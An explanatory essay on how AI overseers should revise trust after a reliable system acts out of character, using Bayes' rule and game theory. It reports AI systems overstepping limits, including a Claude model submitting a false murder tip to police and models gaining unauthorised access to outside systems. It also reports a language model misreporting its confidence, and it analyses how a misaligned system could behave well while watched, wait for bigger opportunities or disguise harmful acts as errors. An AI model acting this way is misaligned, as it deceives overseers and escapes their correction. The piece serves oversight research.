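# How Overseers Should Update Trust When a Reliable AI System Acts Out of Character

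## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

The overseers of an AI system are the people, teams or institutions that decide how much freedom it gets and can restrict or change it. They rely heavily on its track record, meaning what the system has done so far and the conditions under which somebody observed it. A departure is an action that the overseers did not want and that the system's good track record gave them little reason to expect. After a departure, the overseers have to decide how far to revise their trust without knowing why the system acted as it did. Since the Cold War, scholars of international relations have studied the closely related problem of how a government should interpret a foreign leader's break with past conduct.

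In the simplest version of the problem, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites and filling in forms) completes thousands of runs without incident and then takes one action that nobody authorised. Something close to this happened on 18 July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information, that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch. The page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty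 and submitted the form. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it ten weeks later, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. It is arguable whether the model broke a rule, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among things Claude should not have done. A departure is an action the overseers did not want, even if they had not forbidden it.

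### Four explanations

One explanation is random error. A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution, so it occasionally does something it would not do on most repetitions of the same task. If the action was a random error, there is no particular cause to find, and rewriting the instructions would achieve little. The sensible response is to estimate how often such errors occur, decide whether that rate is tolerable given the harm they can do, and require a check, such as human approval, before actions for which the rate is too high.

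The system may instead have misread its situation. It may have mistaken a live police form for practice material, or taken the lack of instructions about forms as permission. The remedy is then mostly outside the model, such as clearer instructions or a test environment with no real police forms. Overseers can keep most of their trust in the system's conduct elsewhere. But the ambiguity that caused the misreading will tend to cause it again if overseers dismiss it as bad luck.

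A third possibility is that the system itself has changed. Its developer may have retrained or replaced it, somebody may have tampered with it, or it may have accumulated notes from earlier sessions that now affect its behavior. The overseers then need to find out when the change happened and undo it if they can. They also have to disregard much of the track record, because the clean runs from before the change came from a system that is no longer running.

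The last explanation is that the system had the relevant objectives all along and the departure was the first time they became visible. "Objectives" here means what a system's behaviour tends to bring about across situations, not just in a single act. The word doesn't imply that the system has an inner life or is plotting. Anthropic interpreted most of the other actions it disclosed along with the police tip as cases of "persistence", in which a model that could not complete its task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A tendency to finish the task whatever stands in the way is an objective in this sense. If standing objectives are the explanation, clearer wording about forms fixes only one of their effects. The overseers also need to restrict the system wherever those objectives could do damage, and to review its record, since some of the clean runs may have been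 clean only because no occasion arose or because the system behaved differently when watched.

These explanations can combine. A system that wrongly believes it is in a simulation and does something destructive has misread its situation, but it may also have revealed how it tends to act when it thinks nothing real is at stake. Distinguishing the explanations still matters because confusing them leads to different harms. Overseers who mistake a misreading for a bad objective withdraw a useful system and may retrain it to fix a fault it does not have. The opposite mistake leads them to patch the prompt and restore the system's autonomy with the bad objective still in place.

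Anthropic provisionally attributes the police tip to the misreading, or something close to it. It thinks the model was producing sample content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose. The company added that its view of these cases "may change with further analysis".

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard tool for weighing explanations against each other is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use when the beliefs are odds. Take two explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $e$. Then

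$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the prior, the odds between the two explanations before the evidence came in. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under $H_1$ than under $H_2$. Multiplying the two gives the fraction on the left, the posterior, which is the odds after the evidence came in.

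Suppose an agent's overseers think it either has objectives they would not accept or is sound but occasionally makes mistakes or misreads things. After a good track record, they put the odds of bad objectives at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. They estimate that an agent with bad objectives would take a certain kind of unauthorised action once in 1,000 runs, and a sound agent once in 10,000. If the agent then takes such an action, the likelihood ratio is 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99 and the probability of bad objectives rises to about 9%. The overseers still think the agent is probably sound, but they have much more reason to worry.

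With the same numbers, a system with bad objectives gets through a run without incident with probability 0.999, and a sound one with probability 0.9999. A clean run therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9991 and barely changes the odds. After a departure, it takes about 2,560 further clean runs to bring the odds back to 1 to 99, so one departure can reasonably weigh as much as thousands of uneventful runs. This calculation assumes that a system with bad objectives departs at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. If it behaves exactly like a sound system whenever someone is watching, every observed clean run has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of them changes the odds.

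It also follows that being startled is a poor guide. Change the example so that the action has a probability of one in a million under both accounts. It is now far more surprising when it comes, and it leaves the odds exactly where they were. A departure matters only as far as it is more probable under one explanation than under another. Rarity alone does no work, and neither does the size of the headline. (Real departures can be very rare indeed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts that turned up four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.)

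Details often help distinguish between the explanations. In the Philadelphia case, the model's false tip asked the police to contact it but gave them no way to do so, and it referred to a description that did not exist. That is roughly what one would expect from filler text, and it would be a poor way to steer a murder investigation. These details favour a misreading over an intent to deceive, which the false tip alone might suggest. They are much less useful for distinguishing a misreading from a random error, because both would produce similar filler.

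The numbers in the example are invented, and this is the weak point of the method when overseers apply it to AI. There is no data on how often models with bad objectives send pointless tips to the police, so overseers have to estimate the likelihoods, and their estimates differ. An overseer who thinks a system with bad objectives would hide them carefully will consider a clumsy, visible departure less probable from such a system than from a sound one, and so will count it slightly in the system's favour. A colleague who thinks bad objectives tend to show in behaviour will treat the same departure as a warning. Both are applying Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about how a badly motivated system behaves, and examining the departure more closely will not resolve that disagreement.

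Political scientists have had this argument about human observers. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) recommend Bayesian inference as the basic model of how governments interpret each other. Psychologists object that people fit the evidence to what they already believe. Dafoe and his colleagues reply that the theory partly predicts this, since the same evidence can count for or against a hypothesis depending on what else the observer believes. They also doubt that policy elites reason perfectly, and they advise identifying the specific, systematic ways in which people deviate from Bayesian inference and building those into the model.

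### What international relations offers

A government watching a rival faces most of the overseer's difficulties. It cannot see the rival's intentions, and it knows the rival may be pretending. Dafoe and colleagues explain that beliefs and motives in world politics are hard to study because they are not directly observable, they depend heavily on context, and actors have incentives to misrepresent them. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. If the government takes a peaceful rival for an aggressor, it can start an arms race or miss a chance for a settlement. If it fails to recognize an aggressor, it may be unprepared for an attack.

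In game theory, an actor's *type* is the hidden characteristic that an observer tries to infer. The simplest version for an AI system has two types, trustworthy and untrustworthy. This division is crude, and a type need not act the same way in every situation. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) point out that game-theoretic models allow a single type to view separate issues differently, in the introduction to *Roundtable Review 14-12*, a set of reviews of political scientist Danielle Lupton's book on leaders' reputations.

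*Reputation* is what observers believe about an actor's type, based on its past behaviour. Because reputation is a fact about the observers, one actor can have several at once. Dafoe and colleagues advise anyone who uses the word to say what the reputation is for and who holds it, which is good advice for AI as well. An agent may have earned a reputation for careful programming among the engineers who use it but have none for how it handles live websites.

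*Resolve* is the willingness of a state or leader to accept losses, above all those from fighting, to get its way. A reputation for resolve is a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and a poor performance at the Vienna summit, President Kennedy worried that he had shown the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a lack of resolve. Scholars have long disagreed about how much past conduct reveals about resolve, and some doubt that such reputations form at all. Debs and colleagues describe the two extremes of this debate. At one extreme, resolve is a fixed disposition, so past actions predict future ones. At the other, it depends entirely on the situation, and observers learn little or nothing from what an actor did last time. Overseers have much the same disagreement when they argue over whether an AI's departure from its usual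 behavior came from the model or from the test environment.

The match is imperfect because overseers of AI usually want to know whether a system will keep within its limits, and seldom whether it would stand firm in a dispute. The nearest equivalents in world politics are reputations for complying with treaties, repaying debts or having limited ambitions, which scholars have studied less than reputations for resolve. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler's *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) criticises recent work in the field for fixating on resolve at the expense of other important types of reputation, and finds that this work still does not fully explain how observers draw their inferences. The structure of the inference carries over more safely than particular findings about who looks tough to whom.

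A *costly signal* is an action that would make an untrustworthy actor lose more than a trustworthy one. For example, a government that is planning an attack loses much more by letting foreign inspectors count its tanks than a government with no such plan. The peaceful government is therefore more likely to consent to inspection, so the likelihood ratio for consent in Bayes' rule is noticeably different from 1. Either government loses almost nothing by giving a speech about peace, so both will give one and the listener learns little. Overseers likewise learn little from a model's statement that it respects its instructions.

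AI differs from the diplomatic case in some large ways. Overseers can do things to a model that no foreign ministry can do to a head of state. They can run it again in the same situation or a slightly altered one. Anthropic did this after one of the break-ins, editing the transcript to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation and then watching what it did. Overseers can also inspect a model's internal workings and retrain it. When OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods, it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had observed and strengthened the model. A model can also be copied, so thousands of instances can act at once, which raises the question of whose record an out-of-character act belongs to.

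Rerunning is the most immediately useful of these powers, because the four explanations predict different results. A random error should rarely recur. A misreading should recur whenever the misleading cue is present and stop when the overseers remove it. If the system has changed, only the new version should act out of character. A standing objective should show up even in situations that have little in common with the first except the opportunity to pursue it. These predictions hold only if the model behaves in the rerun as it would have behaved the first time, and a model that recognises a test may not.

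## Formal models: what past cooperation can and cannot reveal

A system that behaves well because it recognises a test resembles a familiar player in game theory, one who cooperates today in order to betray someone at a better moment. Game theorists have worked out when such an untrustworthy player keeps cooperating and when it betrays, and this also determines how much an observer can learn from its cooperation.

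### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is the standard treatment of how two states that mean each other no harm could find this out. Such states may arm against each other out of fear, and each then takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, a problem known as the security dilemma. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's game with simple numbers, which are enough to derive its results.

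Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type. About the other it knows only the probability $t$ that the other is trustworthy, which Kydd calls trust. A player's payoff depends on its type and on both choices:

| Player's type and choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Trustworthy, defects | 1 | 0 |
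| Untrustworthy, cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy, defects | 2 | 0 |

The types differ only in how they respond to a cooperative partner. A trustworthy player prefers to return the cooperation, and an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it. Both lose the same amount if they cooperate and their partner doesn't.

Suppose the players play once. An untrustworthy player defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A trustworthy player who cooperates gets 2 with probability $t$ and −1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is $2t - (1-t) = 3t - 1$. If it defects, its expected payoff is $t$. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when $3t - 1 \ge t$, which means $t \ge 1/2$.

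Now the two players play the game twice, and each sees the other's first move before choosing the second. The round-one payoffs are the round-two payoffs multiplied by $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ measures the stakes in round one relative to round two. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone. The interesting candidate is the separating equilibrium, in which trustworthy players cooperate in round one and untrustworthy players defect, so the first move reveals each player's type. In round two, trustworthy players cooperate if they are paired with each other, and everyone else defects.

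For this to hold, a trustworthy player must be willing to go first. Cooperating gives it $\alpha(3t-1)$ in round one and, if the other turns out to be trustworthy, 2 in round two. Defecting gives it $\alpha t$ and then nothing, because the other side now takes it for untrustworthy. So it cooperates if

$$\alpha(3t-1) + 2t \ge \alpha t, \quad\text{which means}\quad \alpha(1-2t) \le 2t.$$

An untrustworthy player must also be unwilling to pretend. Defecting at once gives it $2\alpha t$. Pretending gives it $\alpha t - \alpha(1-t) = \alpha(2t-1)$ in round one, and then the chance to exploit a trusting partner in round two, worth $2t$. So it defects at once if

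$$2\alpha t \ge \alpha(2t-1) + 2t, \quad\text{which means}\quad \alpha \ge 2t.$$

When $t$ is below 1/2, separation therefore needs first-round stakes $\alpha$ between $2t$ and $2t/(1-2t)$. With $t = 0.25$, the range is 0.5 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a trustworthy player expects 0.3 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, while an untrustworthy player expects 0.4 from defecting at once and only 0.1 from pretending. If the stakes fall to 0.2, the untrustworthy player does better by pretending, 0.4 against 0.1. If they rise to 2, even the trustworthy player does better by defecting.

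Outside the window the game goes differently:

| Trust | First-round stakes | What happens in round one | What cooperation reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t \ge 1/2$ | below $2t$ | Both types cooperate (pooling) | Nothing |
| $t < 1/2$ | below $2t$ | Trustworthy players cooperate, untrustworthy ones sometimes do (mixed) | A little |
| Any | $2t$ or more, and no more than $2t/(1-2t)$ if $t < 1/2$ | Only trustworthy players cooperate (separating) | The type |
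| $t < 1/2$ | above $2t/(1-2t)$ | Both types defect (pooling) | Nobody cooperates |

In the mixed case, there is a limit to how often untrustworthy players can pretend to be trustworthy. A trustworthy player will not cooperate in round two unless its trust has risen to at least 1/2, and if it never cooperates, nobody gains by pretending. If trust starts at $t = 0.25$, cooperation in round one must have a likelihood ratio of at least 3 to raise it to 1/2, so untrustworthy players can pretend at most a third of the time. Cooperation is therefore some evidence of trustworthiness, but much less than proof.

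So cooperation at low stakes says little, because an untrustworthy player would also have cooperated. It gives up a small gain now and keeps its chance at a large one. Defection at very high stakes can be just as uninformative, since frightened trustworthy players defect as well. Kydd's general condition for reassurance is that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. (In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found the effects of the stakes that the game predicts, but much less cooperation.)

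### Paying to be believed

Kydd's players signal by exposing themselves to a risk. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two other ways to signal. A leader can *sink costs* by spending something up front, for example by mobilising troops. The leader can instead *tie hands*, spending nothing at first but arranging to suffer for backing down, typically by making a public threat that voters would resent the leader for abandoning.

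In Fearon's analysis, leaders never bluff with either signal in equilibrium, meaning that they never send the signal and then fail to respond when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that real leaders do not always behave as if the reasoning against bluffing applied to them, and left that as a puzzle.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's list has only two of the four mechanisms. A cost can fall now or later, and it can be unconditional or depend on what the signaller does afterwards, which makes four combinations. Quek adds *installment costs*, which fall later whatever the signaller does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, and *reducible costs*, which the signaller incurs at once but can offset by keeping its word. The four combinations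 are a useful checklist for assessing any reassuring act, because a cost that both types would bear equally willingly cannot separate them.

### Enemies who wait

Most track records contain many more than two rounds. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show that it is reliable only through its actions. In this setting, an enemy has good reason to imitate a friend, because accurate information leads people to rely on it, and their reliance makes a later lie valuable. The enemy therefore tells the truth until it can gain enough from lying.

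Suppose a discovered lie would lose the enemy future influence worth 100. The enemy then answers honestly whenever lying would gain it less than 100. A friend would give the same answers, so they do not change the odds that the system is a friend, however many there are. An overseer judging such a record should look at the largest temptation in it and pay little attention to its length.

In Sobel's theory, accurate information is useful even when it comes from an enemy, and Sobel offers this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. People who keep the rewards of continued trust high and the gains from any single betrayal low can get good service from either a friend or an enemy, though they don't find out which one they have.

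Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find similar patience in a model of espionage. A target who thinks a spy may be listening hedges what it communicates. A spy who is listening always waits at first, which leads the target to communicate more openly. The spy then exploits that openness later.

An enemy in noisy surroundings may not need to wait for one large betrayal. Noor and Payró (2026) model a prey animal that listens to a forest and decides whether to be vigilant. In a safe forest the noise is random. In a dangerous one a predator makes some of the noise by stepping closer, and it decides whether to step after learning whether nature is making a noise in that period. Similarly, if overseers attribute departures to random error and tolerate them up to some ordinary rate, a system can escape detection by error counts if it keeps its harmful acts below that rate and makes them look like errors.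 Overseers might still expose it by checking whether the errors tend towards the same outcome, since random errors should have no common direction.

### Choices that the other side can hardly affect

In a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concludes that states of good intent can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The algebra supports this. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/2, $2t$ is smaller than $2t/(1-2t)$, so some first-round stakes always separate the types. But the width of this window is $4t^2/(1-2t)$, which shrinks much faster than trust does. At $t = 0.05$, the window runs from 0.1 to about 0.111, so two governments would have to find an issue worth between 10 and 11 per cent of the main one, and agree on that value. At every level of trust and stakes, there is also an equilibrium in which everybody defects in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside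 as unrealistic, and Yoder and Haynes do the same. The game therefore shows that building trust is possible, but not that it is assured.

Roseanne McManus and her coauthors are less hopeful about signals of this kind. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises their 2026 article, "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", as arguing that domestic policies are often more useful for building trust between rivals than foreign policy actions such as arms reductions. In their baseline game, states can signal only through foreign policy. If trust is below a minimum level, both sides defect throughout, and no equilibrium includes cooperation in the first round.

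Most of the apparent contradiction with Kydd arises because the baseline game gives both rounds equal stakes, while Kydd lets the players start smaller. Setting $\alpha = 1$ in Yoder and Haynes's numbers also produces a floor, since separation then requires $1 \le 2t/(1-2t)$, which fails whenever $t$ is below 1/4. The remaining disagreement is about whether distrustful governments can in practice find an issue of exactly the right size. Sceptics have long doubted it, and the narrow range of workable sizes at low trust supports their view.

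McManus and her coauthors get around the problem with what they call payoff independence. The benefit of cutting one's arsenal depends heavily on whether the rival cuts too, whereas the benefit of reforming a welfare system or freeing dissidents depends mostly on whether the government wants that kind of country. A trustworthy government can make such a choice with little fear of exploitation, so an untrustworthy one can't use that fear as an excuse for not making it.

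They measure independence with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and let $k$ be the loss from being the only one to cooperate and $L$ the value that a trustworthy state would get from cheating. If

$$\beta > \frac{k}{1+k-L}$$

holds for both sides, trust-building is possible even when each is almost certain that the other is hostile. With their illustrative values, $k = 0.9$ and $L = -0.1$, the threshold is 0.45. Above it the government no longer has to choose an issue of carefully judged size, because a trustworthy state prefers the cooperative option however much is at stake.

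The argument holds only if domestic and foreign preferences are related, and how they are related depends on the observer. American officials during the Cold War took some reassurance from dictators' crackdowns on communists, but the same crackdowns would have given Moscow little reassurance. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus had made a related argument about resolve in 2023. In their model, a domestic choice can affect a state's reputation at least as much as the decision to fight in an earlier crisis, if the choice matters enough at home and involves costs similar to those of fighting. A leader who cares a great deal about the domestic outcome is unlikely to sacrifice it to impress foreigners.

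### What would cost a misaligned system more

Between an AI system and its overseers, unlike between two wary states, the doubt is mostly on the overseers' side, and they generally reward a clean record with more autonomy. To adapt Kydd's payoffs to this case, suppose the system is sure its overseers will cooperate as long as it does. An untrustworthy system that betrays them in the first round gets $2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, a gain of $\alpha$, but forfeits the 2 it could have taken from them later. It therefore reveals itself in the first round only if $\alpha \ge 2$, when the first opportunity is at least twice as large as the later one.

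Overseers usually give an AI system small tasks first and larger ones later, so at almost every step a misaligned system can expect a better opportunity to misbehave later. If it plans ahead, it has a reason to keep behaving well, and its clean runs do not distinguish it from an aligned system. Gradual promotion is still sensible, because it limits the damage a bad system can do early on and catches those that do not plan. But it cannot show that a system will behave well at the last step, when there is no better opportunity left to wait for.

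Raising the stakes early would be more informative but also more dangerous. Unlike governments, overseers can avoid this danger by staging the temptation. They can give a system what looks like an unguarded password or a chance to disable its monitoring, when both are fake. The test separates the types only if the system believes the temptation is real. Evaluation awareness, a system's belief (right or wrong) that it is in a test or simulation, removes the temptation and gives the system an easy opportunity to look good.

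A little notation shows why behaviour that a system believes to be unobserved is so valuable. Let $G$ be what a misaligned system would gain from a forbidden act, $V$ the value to it of continued trust, and $q$ the probability it assigns to getting caught. It acts when

$$G > qV.$$

Under close supervision, the chance of discovery $q$ is near 1, and only a very large gain would tempt a misaligned system to misbehave. If the system thinks the chance is one in a hundred, a gain worth a hundredth of its future is enough. Restraint is then evidence of alignment even when the stakes are small, because many more misaligned systems would have given in. The system acts on its belief about whether it is observed, so overseers learn most when they are watching and it thinks they are not, and least when they are not watching but it suspects they are.

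This is also the closest thing in AI to an independent domestic choice. If a system thinks nobody will ever know what it did, it does not expect its payoff to depend on how the overseers respond, so it has no reason to perform for them. The method becomes less informative once systems come to expect staged temptations, because $q$ then rises for real opportunities as well as staged ones. That may deter bad behaviour, but both types would then behave well, so good behaviour would again not help overseers tell them apart.

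Other candidates for a costly signal are weaker than they first appear. If the developer would retrain a system anyway, the system's agreement to retraining tells the developer little, even when the retraining would erase its objectives, because refusing would gain it nothing. Fearon's two signals, sinking costs and tying hands, similarly transfer poorly to AI systems because the overseers control both the resources and the penalties. An AI system owns almost nothing it could give up, and it has no voters to punish it for breaking a commitment.

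Reporting a hole in the monitoring is better evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system would give up an opening it might have used, while an aligned one loses nothing. The report is weaker evidence if the system knows of several holes and mentions only one, or expects the overseers to find that one soon anyway. Excellent work on tools for catching misaligned systems is similar evidence, but overseers may be unable to tell it from work that is slightly and deliberately worse.

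### Good surprises and bad surprises

This seems to imply that bad behaviour always counts against a system and good behaviour never counts for it, which has been a point of dispute in arguments about AI risk. Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect alignment to be extremely difficult, complain that pessimists treat strange or harmful conduct in new situations as evidence for their view but don't treat good conduct in new situations as evidence against it. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect bad cases so early and barely changed their minds when some appeared. On their view, a system pursuing a goal other than the intended one will still work well while it cannot escape control, so they are not surprised when it does.

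Part of the complaint rests on a theorem. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a system is misaligned and $b$ a bad result on some test. Then

$$P(M) = P(M \mid b)\,P(b) + P(M \mid \text{not } b)\,P(\text{not } b).$$

An overseer's current probability that a system is misaligned should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after a test, weighted by how likely each result is. If a failed test would raise that probability, a passed test must lower it, so an overseer can't consistently treat a failure as alarming and a pass as no evidence.

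The two movements need not be the same size, however. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, a misaligned system fails the test 20% of the time, and an aligned one fails 1% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of misalignment to about 69%, while a pass lowers it to about 8.2%. The large movement is rare and the small one is common, so they balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities. This asymmetry is not prejudice, though an onlooker could easily mistake it for that.

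The dispute is more complicated because "misaligned" covers systems that would behave quite differently. Suppose overseers think a system is aligned with probability 90%, misaligned and careless with probability 8%, and misaligned and patient with probability 2%. They run tests that a careless system would certainly fail and an aligned or patient one would certainly pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned at all falls from 10% to about 2.2%, while the chance that it is patiently misaligned rises from 2% to about 2.2%. People who argue over whether a clean record is "evidence of deception" may only be disagreeing about which of these probabilities they mean.

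The same reasoning is a problem for pessimists too. If they fear a system clever enough to hide its bad objectives, they should not count clumsy public failures as direct support. They can still argue that these failures show that current training tends to produce bad objectives, which a more capable successor might share and hide better. That is a reasonable inference, but it is about the training process, so good behaviour from many systems trained the same way should count against it. If both sides wrote down before a test how each result would change their estimates, they would settle much of this disagreement. They could also see whether either side's estimate moves in the same direction whatever the result.

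### The Confidence Game

In Kydd's game, each player sees what the other did in the first round. A user who delegates a task to an AI agent often sees less. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation. A user can do a task herself at effort $e$ and be certain to succeed, or pay an agent a smaller fee $c$ and risk failure. Success is worth $r$, so she does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above $1 - (e-c)/r$. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It may be honest or strategic, and its ability may be high or low. A strategic agent cares only about collecting fees. The user finds out how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

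Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, because even an honest agent sometimes fails at easy tasks. A strategic agent would therefore claim high confidence even when it lacked it, since it would face no penalty for doing so.

How often a strategic agent bluffs, by claiming high confidence on a hard task, depends on its reputation. When the user thinks very well of the agent, its reputation survives a failure, so the agent bluffs on every hard task. When one failure would end the relationship, the agent weighs the fee now against the fee later. Suppose it puts weight $\delta$ on the present and $1-\delta$ on the future, and succeeds at a hard task with probability $\rho^-$. It then bluffs every time if $\delta > (1-\rho^-)(1-\delta)$,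 and some of the time if it is more patient. The more overseers trust a system's honesty, the more readily they excuse a single failure, and the more bluffing they can end up excusing.

The agent might also do the opposite and claim low confidence on an easy task, so that the user does the work herself and learns nothing about the agent. In the model, this happens only when the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

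Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place, across 100 combinations of user beliefs and patience. They told the model its true chance of success each time, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less often than it should have under the theory. Where the only equilibrium was to always bluff, it bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how safe its own reputation was. The experiment shows what the model does when someone presents it with these incentives, but does not show that it pursues fees in ordinary work.

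On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right, it was overconfident even when the researchers simply asked for its confidence, which averaged 82% while its accuracy was 73%. Playing the game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, from 0.285 to 0.139, which made the model's reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

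The researchers calculated that, with the bluffing they had measured in the first experiment, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of the benefit that an honest agent would have brought her. Even if she knew exactly how the agent bluffs, she could not recover 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need. This share is largest when her trust is highest, reaching 95% when she puts the probability of honesty at 0.9.

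## Formal models: when the actor itself may have changed

In Kydd's and Sobel's games, a player's type is fixed before play begins. An observer may take a long time to discover it, but anything the observer learns stays true. Real governments and AI systems change, sometimes without outsiders noticing. Once observers allow for such changes, old evidence counts for less, and a single departure after a long good record can be far more worrying.

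Suppose a trustworthy system departs in 0.1% of periods (a period might be a day's work) and an untrustworthy one in 10%. A departure is then 100 times as likely from an untrustworthy system as from a trustworthy one. The overseers start with a 1% probability that their system is untrustworthy, watch it for 100 periods without a departure, and then see one. The rates are invented, but the overseers' conclusion depends at least as much on whether they assume the system can change from one type to the other.

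### A type that never changes

An untrustworthy system gets through a period cleanly with probability 0.9 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.999, so each clean period multiplies the odds of untrustworthiness by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9009. If the type is fixed, the odds after 100 clean periods are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.999}\right)^{100}\approx 3.0\times 10^{-7}.$$

The departure multiplies this by 100, which gives a probability of about 0.003%. The overseers would reasonably attribute the departure to error. A second departure straight afterwards would raise the probability only to 0.3%, and a third would raise it to 23%. They would need to see four in a row before they thought the system more likely untrustworthy than not.

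An untrustworthy system that understood this could take advantage of it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied what such a player does in the long run. The player might be a firm that serves a succession of customers, each of whom buys once. The customers think the firm may be committed to high quality whatever the temptation, but a normal firm simply maximises its profit. They see only noisy signs of how hard the firm worked. Cripps and colleagues proved that a normal firm cannot keep up the pretence of commitment for ever, because the customers almost surely learn its type in the end.

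As the firm succeeds in building a reputation, customers' beliefs settle and each new signal moves them less, so cutting a corner once does the firm almost no harm. It therefore cuts corners repeatedly, and the small lapses add up until customers can tell it from a committed firm. This result depends on the noise in the signals. If customers saw every action, one lapse would expose the firm, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. The theorem also doesn't specify when customers will find out, which might be long after the lapses have done their damage.

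Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the observers' uncertainty. The simplest candidate is an actor whose type can change.

### A type that can change unseen

Now suppose that in each period a trustworthy system has a 0.1% chance of becoming untrustworthy without the overseers seeing it, and that it never changes back. This is the switching rate. If $o$ is the odds of untrustworthiness going into a period, and the period is clean, the odds going into the next one are

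$$o' = \frac{0.9009\,o + 0.001}{0.999}.$$

The clean period lowers the odds by about a tenth, and the possibility of an unseen change then adds about 0.001. When the odds are high, the reduction is larger than the addition and trust grows. When they are low enough, the two cancel out. This happens at

$$o^* = \frac{0.001}{0.999-0.9009}\approx 0.0102,$$

a probability of about 1.0%. Overseers who began with a suspicion of 20% would be down to 8.7% after 10 clean periods, 2.8% after 25 and 1.1% after 50. After that the record has almost nothing left to give. They would be at 1.0% after 100 periods and at 1.0% after 10,000.

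The overseers in the example began at 1%, and after 100 clean periods they are still there. If they had not watched the system, the accumulated chance of a change would have raised the probability to about 10%. Watching therefore keeps their trust from falling, but it can't raise it further.

A departure now multiplies the odds of untrustworthiness, 0.0102, by 100, which raises the probability to about 50%. A second departure immediately afterward raises it to about 99%. If 50 clean periods follow the first departure instead, the probability falls to 1.6%.

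The levelling-off occurs because an untrustworthy system in this example departs about once in ten periods, so a system that had changed more than 50 periods ago would almost certainly have departed by now. The remaining possibility is that it changed recently, and its behaviour before then has no bearing on that.

A simpler calculation also gives roughly 50%. Trustworthy systems turn untrustworthy at some rate, and each one that does eventually produces a first departure. Trustworthy systems also depart by mistake at some rate. When a departure ends a long clean record, the odds that it came from a changed system are therefore roughly the first rate divided by the second. Here both are 0.1%, so the odds are about even. How often an untrustworthy system departs hardly matters, as long as it departs much more often than a trustworthy one and the record is long enough for the probability to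 have settled.

Varying the switching rate and keeping everything else the same gives these results:

| Switching rate per period | Probability of untrustworthiness after 100 clean periods | After one departure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% |

Even a one-in-a-million chance per period that the system's type changes makes the departure about 35 times more worrying than it would be if the type were fixed. Overseers can estimate the error rate by running a system many times, but the switching rate is much harder to estimate because they would need to know how often systems like theirs have changed unnoticed.

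### Spending a good name

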